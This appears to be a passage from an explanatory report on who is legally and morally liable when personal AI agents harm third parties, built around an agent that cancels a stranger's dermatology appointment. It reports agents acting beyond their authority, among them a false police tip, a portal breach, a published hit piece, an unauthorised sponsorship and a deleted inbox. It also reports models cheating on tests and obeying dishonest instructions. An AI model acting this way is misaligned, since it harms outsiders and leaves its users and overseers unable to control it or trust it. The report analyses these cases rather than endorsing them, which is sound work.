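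The SAFE AI Act would deal with this most directly. The AI policy publication Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is almost exactly the stranger's case. Depending on the final wording, he might not have to show that anyone was careless.

The Act is a long way from becoming law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented only an outline on 19 November, and Don Beyer, one of the three sponsors, said they were still seeking comments on the text. In early December the Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. If Instinct's agent cancelled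 the appointment using another company's model, the Act might make that model's developer liable and leave Instinct's liability to ordinary law.

Other proposals overlap with it. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that reasonable care would not be a defence under the act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as covering both developers and operators. Hawley said when announcing the plan that AI firms would be responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, which hardly describes a user who typed "get me in with a dermatologist soon".

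### Two incidents in which a company had to answer

The best-known harms to outsiders in 2026 happened outside personal errands. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 think up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, as Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports. The tip was marked as spam, but it could otherwise have wasted detectives' time or given a grieving family false hope.

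According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the incident on 7 October. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable. Two days later, Anthropic published an account of the incident and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The White House's AI task force responded the same day by warning that companies must disclose incidents immediately, but it didn't specify what would happen to those that don't.

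In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had to account for the breach, as Anthropic did for the one in Philadelphia.

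Neither company's agent was acting for a customer, which made it much easier to say who was responsible. Both companies had the records and a reason to check them, yet they took months to tell the people affected. These delays suggest that people harmed by someone else's personal agent could wait even longer to find out, because the user may see only "Your appointment is on Thursday" and the provider may never hear that anything went wrong.

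Yao describes a case closer to a personal agent. In February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent that appeared to run on OpenClaw. The agent then wrote and published a "hit piece" about him. Its operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to contribute code and write blog posts, with minimal instructions, and had not read the post before it was published. The operator's conduct is harder to defend than the dermatology user's, because an offensive post is fairly easy to foresee when an unsupervised agent can publish under those conditions.

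### Proving what caused the harm

The clinic's log will probably show the cancellation in the stranger's own name, which makes it hard for him to discover that an agent was responsible. Even if he does, his injury depended on several things, all of them necessary: the user's request, the model that planned the errand, perhaps another company's booking service, the clinic's weak link and the six-week wait. He has to show that somebody's fault caused the injury, and that he would have needed less treatment if he had seen the doctor on Thursday.

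An investigator can rerun a software agent's errand to gather evidence, which isn't possible with human conduct. Suppose the stranger blames the provider for leaving out an instruction not to touch other people's bookings. In 10,000 runs on a copy of the clinic's site, the agent cancels someone's appointment 40 times without the instruction and 10 times with it. The missing instruction therefore caused about 30 of the 40 cancellations, or 75%. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that his account is more likely than not to be true, so 75% would be good evidence. If the instruction had reduced the cancellations only from 40 to 30, the figure would be 25%, and he would probably lose on this point.

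The test works only if the provider has kept the same model and the investigator can reproduce the website and the user's data. Providers replace their models every few months and lawsuits take years, so a duty to preserve old versions might matter as much as a duty to keep logs.

Foreseeability causes a different problem. Yao argues that a user can't predict the steps an agent will choose and a developer can't predict the particular mistake, so proximate cause may become a fiction that courts apply after the fact. Some scholars reply that courts should describe the risk more generally. A provider could foresee that agents sometimes get around obstacles in ways they shouldn't, even if nobody foresaw that this agent would change this booking number. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but doubts that it can divide the blame among several parties.

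Yao uses the log to find where the agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one case, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to commit him to pay for a sponsorship. In the dermatology errand, the departure comes when the agent alters the link. The provider bears most of the blame if the agent did this without telling anyone, but the user bears most of it if the agent first wrote "I can free a slot by cancelling another patient's visit" and she approved.

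Two legal tools could help the stranger recover compensation. The EU directive lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Joint and several liability lets a claimant collect the full sum from any one of the parties at fault. If a court blamed the provider for 60% of the $60,000, the clinic for 30% and the user for 10%, the stranger could collect everything from the provider, which would then have to recover $24,000 from the other two. LawAI, a research institute, recommends that Congress adopt joint and several liability for harms involving AI. This rule can be harsh on whichever party has the most money, but without it the injured stranger would have to pursue all three defendants to collect the full sum.

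### Proposals for reform

Some reformers would make providers strictly liable, so they would have to pay for the harm their agents cause however careful they had been. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 to adopt this rule for AI developers. Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, claimants wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. But the bill covers only catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so it wouldn't help the stranger. The institute has also drafted a separate product liability bill that treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else substantially and unforeseeably alters the model.

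Solicitors Journal reports worries that strict liability could discourage companies from offering agents and that it treats careful and careless companies alike. The second worry is overstated, because a careful company causes fewer accidents and so pays less. The first depends on how much harm agents do. At the invented rate of one cancellation per million errands, full compensation would add two cents to the cost of an errand, which wouldn't stop anyone from offering it. At a hundred times that rate, it would add $2, and some errands would no longer be worth offering. Arguably, errands that are profitable only because strangers bear the cost shouldn't be offered.

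The worry is stronger for volunteers who write free software and couldn't pay a large claim. One compromise borrows from the law on animals. In common law countries, the keeper of a tame animal is usually liable only if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild one may be liable regardless. Similarly, an agent that only looks up opening times could fall under ordinary negligence, and one with broad power to act could fall under strict liability. This would give providers a reason not to request permissions that an errand doesn't need.

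A second proposal is to define a standard of care for agents. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard has four parts. In the dermatology errand, the agent would roughly have to check that a booking belongs to its user (constraint verification), be open about what it doesn't know (epistemic transparency), consult her before changing the plan (runtime grounding), and keep a record that an investigator can use (forensic logging).

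A provider could treat such a standard as a checklist and escape liability by building all four features badly. Courts can avoid this by examining what the agent did as well as which features it had. No competent secretary would cancel another patient's visit to get her employer an earlier one, so the agent's conduct was unreasonable whatever safeguards it had. The stranger could then rely on the log without investigating how the company trained its model. He would still get nothing if the agent had behaved reasonably and harmed him anyway. The main advantage of strict liability is that it would compensate him in that case.

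Either rule does little for the person harmed if the party at fault can't pay. Compulsory insurance could help, but it is hard to price. Writing as an actuary in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li says that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't behave the same way every time. Li's examples include an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Agents could also fail together. If a faulty update made a million copies of an agent cancel strangers' appointments on the same morning, an insurer would face all the claims at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently.

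Insurers have handled new risks before by capping what they pay and raising prices for clients with poor safeguards, and they would have better data if companies had to report incidents. Insurance is a reasonable answer for ordinary harms but a poor one for a failure that affects everyone at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) treats quick relief for victims as a separate approach from assigning blame or relying on markets, and considers how to combine the three. A compensation fund paid for by providers, for example, could give the stranger his $120 without a lawsuit, though it would do little to make any one provider more careful unless those with worse records had to contribute more.

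None of this helps a person who doesn't know whose agent harmed him. Agent identifiers would attach a traceable code to what an agent does, much as South and colleagues' tokens do for permissions. A starting point could be Senator Warner's proposed registry, which CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes as a list of trusted agents. A code on every booking might let companies track the user from one website to the next, and it would make it easier for businesses such as United to block agents. Licence plates offer a model for protecting privacy, because other drivers can see the number but can't normally look up the owner's name. The clinic could likewise record a code that changes with each errand, and the provider would reveal who was behind it only after a formal complaint. Blocking is harder to prevent without a rule that limits when businesses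 may refuse agents. People who want to do harm will run agents without a code, but the user in this example meant no harm, and her provider would have attached a code automatically.

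## Does the user remain morally responsible for what the agent does?

A court could find that the user took reasonable care and order the provider to compensate the patient whose appointment the agent cancelled. The patient might still ask whether the user did anything wrong. She benefited when he lost his appointment, but she never meant to take one from anyone.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. The Blog of the APA (2023), a philosophy site, calls these the control condition and the knowledge condition. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who meets both conditions.

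An ordinary machine comes with a manual, or at least a shared understanding of how it behaves. Someone who switches it on knows what to expect and so accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a person who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

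Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for what such machines do, and unrealistic to give the machines up, so society has to find a way to deal with the resulting gap in responsibility.

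Today's agents choose steps that nobody planned, though they mostly don't retrain themselves during an errand as the lift does. The user in the dermatologist example didn't know that changing a number in a link could cancel a stranger's visit, and the provider never told the model to try it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) applies the argument to an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a user's lawful goal. Krook adds the problem of "many hands", in which so many people and systems contribute to a bad outcome that no single person is clearly responsible for it.

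### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

The user did control the decision to delegate, and she could know that agents make mistakes even if she couldn't predict this one. Similarly, someone who lends a car to a reckless friend shares the blame for a crash even if she didn't foresee exactly how it would happen. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and gives an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility" for the agent.

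That seems too harsh on someone who asks a mainstream agent to book a doctor's appointment, because she has little reason to think the request is dangerous. The argument becomes stronger as the risks become better known. Krook proposes that users be strictly liable in criminal law for risks that are common knowledge. A user who has read about agents sending unapproved emails also has less of a moral excuse than the first person whose agent did this.

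The parties can also assign responsibility in advance. If a provider promises to explain and put right whatever its agent does, the stranger gets an apology and a new appointment, even if nobody could have foreseen the cancellation. The promise makes the provider accountable but not blameworthy, though an explanation and a remedy may be most of what the stranger wants.

Some gaps in responsibility are failures of design. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility for what agents do is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable "under current designs". In one of its cases, those who may be to blame include developers who gave an agent unrestricted access to the command line. Similarly, a provider is to blame if it left out a simple check on whose booking its agent was cancelling.

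Matthias would reply that machines learning by trial and error must sometimes make errors, and that people can't always supervise them. This is convincing for a lift that has to respond within seconds, but an agent booking a doctor's appointment can wait while a program checks a name. The remaining responsibility gap covers harms that a careful provider couldn't have prevented and a careful user couldn't have foreseen, and people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault.

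### Blaming the person who tapped "approve"

Another danger is that the wrong person gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to the person nearest an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

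During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They thought there was too much water because the control room had no direct indicator of the level in a crucial tank. Early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. American coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them. Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but argues that they received more blame than their control over the system justified.

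The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

Suppose the user seeking a dermatologist appointment receives the message "Thursday at 2 p.m., free cancellation. Approve?" and taps yes. The agent then cancels another patient's visit to get the slot. She approved only a time, though the record of her approval in the log makes it easy to blame her. Like the Therac-25 technician, she saw no warning on the screen. A clear warning about the other patient would have given her both knowledge of the cancellation and control over it.

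Blame is harder to assign if the warning was in the ninth line of a long plan and this was her fortieth approval of the day. She could have read it, but the provider could have foreseen that she wouldn't, since people pay less attention as requests pile up, so both deserve some blame. Bank terms that treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer do not make this distinction. Elish describes a similar mismatch in aviation, where American rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft even though software does most of the flying.

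### Delegation and dishonesty

Some users may delegate partly to avoid blame they deserve. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a standard test of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

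In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. In the second, which had 801 participants, about half of those given the option to delegate did so. The two studies gave very similar results.

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each number | about 95% |
| Through explicit rules | State which number the program should report for each roll | about 75% |
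| Through example data | Choose a set of honest, partly inflated or fully dishonest reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Through a general goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to state the lie, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, she can ask for profit and leave the method to the program, although lying is the only way to increase the profit. Köbis and colleagues argue that people resist cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and a vague goal lets them take the money without asking for a lie.

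The 15% figure slightly exaggerates the effect. The researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as cheating, and some of them may not have understood what that setting would do.

The effect was also smaller when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with personal agents. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't request significantly more cheating from the model than from the human. But an errand such as "get me in soon" states a goal without a method, so in that respect it is more like the dial than like an instruction about reporting dice.

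Humans and models differed much more in whether they obeyed. Human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended, yet they carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 95% in the die task. In a second task, where participants had to report their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time. A user who hints at something dishonest to a model therefore loses a safeguard, because a human assistant might have refused.

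The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The researchers also tried six ways of warning them. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message worked best, but it is impractical because someone has to write a new ban for each task and a dishonest user has no reason to include one.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the compliance rates may not apply to current agents. Newer models still break rules to reach a goal, even when nobody asks them to. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6-Sol took forbidden shortcuts in 12.6% of its runs in a British government test of hacking skills.

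In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated a language model about as generously whether another person had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over from them at random. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest that agents that behave morally could increase cooperation at first, but eventually make cooperative people less common and reduce the demand for such agents.

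### How observers divide the blame

Observers blame a user much less when she names only a goal. In an experiment from Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. They then rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100.

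| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| Neither: the AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

Participants blamed the user who asked for money in general terms almost exactly as much as the one who hadn't asked for it at all. Nothing in the story suggested that she expected a crime, so they may have assumed she was innocent.

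Users also received less blame when the story divided the work among more parties. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, ratings for a user who had given only a goal fell significantly, while those for the AI hardly changed. In another experiment, they described the AI as a language model that planned the crime and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, though her request was the same. A provider's technical account of an accident might therefore make the user seem less responsible, even if it added nothing new about what she did.

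Participants in those experiments could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less, but jurors have to divide the fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each judging two of four invented cases. In one, a restaurant owner shares a server with his neighbour's shop and tells an AI system, "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" The server is full, so the system deletes old orders without asking. Most belong to the neighbour, who loses $100,000. He had ignored advice to label and back up his files.

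About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that software can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of the AI's share to the user or the victim instead of the company.

Much of this could be simple rescaling. If a juror assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, removing the AI and keeping the other shares in proportion gives the victim about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. But in 27% of the answers, the company received less than this method would give it. One participant who started with the 10/40/35/15 split ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. No comparison group answered twice without being told about the law, so some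 of these changes may have been second thoughts. Still, they fit Elish's account, except that the victim can end up in the crumple zone too.

Studies disagree about whether people blame a machine more than the person behind it. In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act by itself more than they blamed its owner. People may also judge their own use of AI generously, so a user's own view of who was at fault is weak evidence. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* found that students with open access to ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and blame the AI for errors.

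### Innocent, careless and convenient vagueness

Two users can send an agent the same vague request and deserve very different amounts of blame, depending on why they left the details out.

A user isn't to blame for a vague request if she had no reason to think the missing detail mattered. The user who wanted a dermatologist appointment didn't know that her agent could cancel strangers' appointments, so she isn't to blame for the cancellation. If she finds out on Wednesday, though, she should offer to give the slot back, because keeping it would be her own decision, made knowing that someone else had lost it.

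A user is careless when her request leaves out something she knows, or could easily find out, and should realise might matter. The restaurant owner knew that the server held his neighbour's data and could have said so in one sentence. He deserves only modest blame because he had no technical skills and his neighbour had promised to manage the server. The company seems more at fault for letting its system delete files without asking. In general, a careless user deserves more blame when the harm was easier to foresee and the missing detail easier to add, but still less than someone who wanted the harm.

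A vague request is convenient for a user who would rather not know how the agent gets the result. Suppose she suspects that her agent will exaggerate her symptoms to the clinic, and writes "get me in this week, I don't care how". She could have forbidden it to lie, and she knew enough to see why she should. She therefore deserves nearly as much blame as if she had asked for the lie. The participants who turned the dial to "maximize profit" are similarly to blame, provided they understood what that setting did.

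Observers can't tell from a request alone whether the user is being vague innocently, but her earlier conduct may help. If she learned in March that her agent had described a rash as a changing mole, and she sends the same request in June without telling it to be accurate, her vagueness is no longer innocent. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. An agent could, for example, show the user its description of her symptoms before sending it to the clinic. An innocent user could then correct any errors, and a user who approved a false description couldn't later claim she hadn't known about it.

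Moral blame doesn't have to be divided into shares that add up to 100 percent, the way a jury divides fault. A user who hoped her agent would lie and a provider that knowingly sold an agent that would lie can both be fully to blame.
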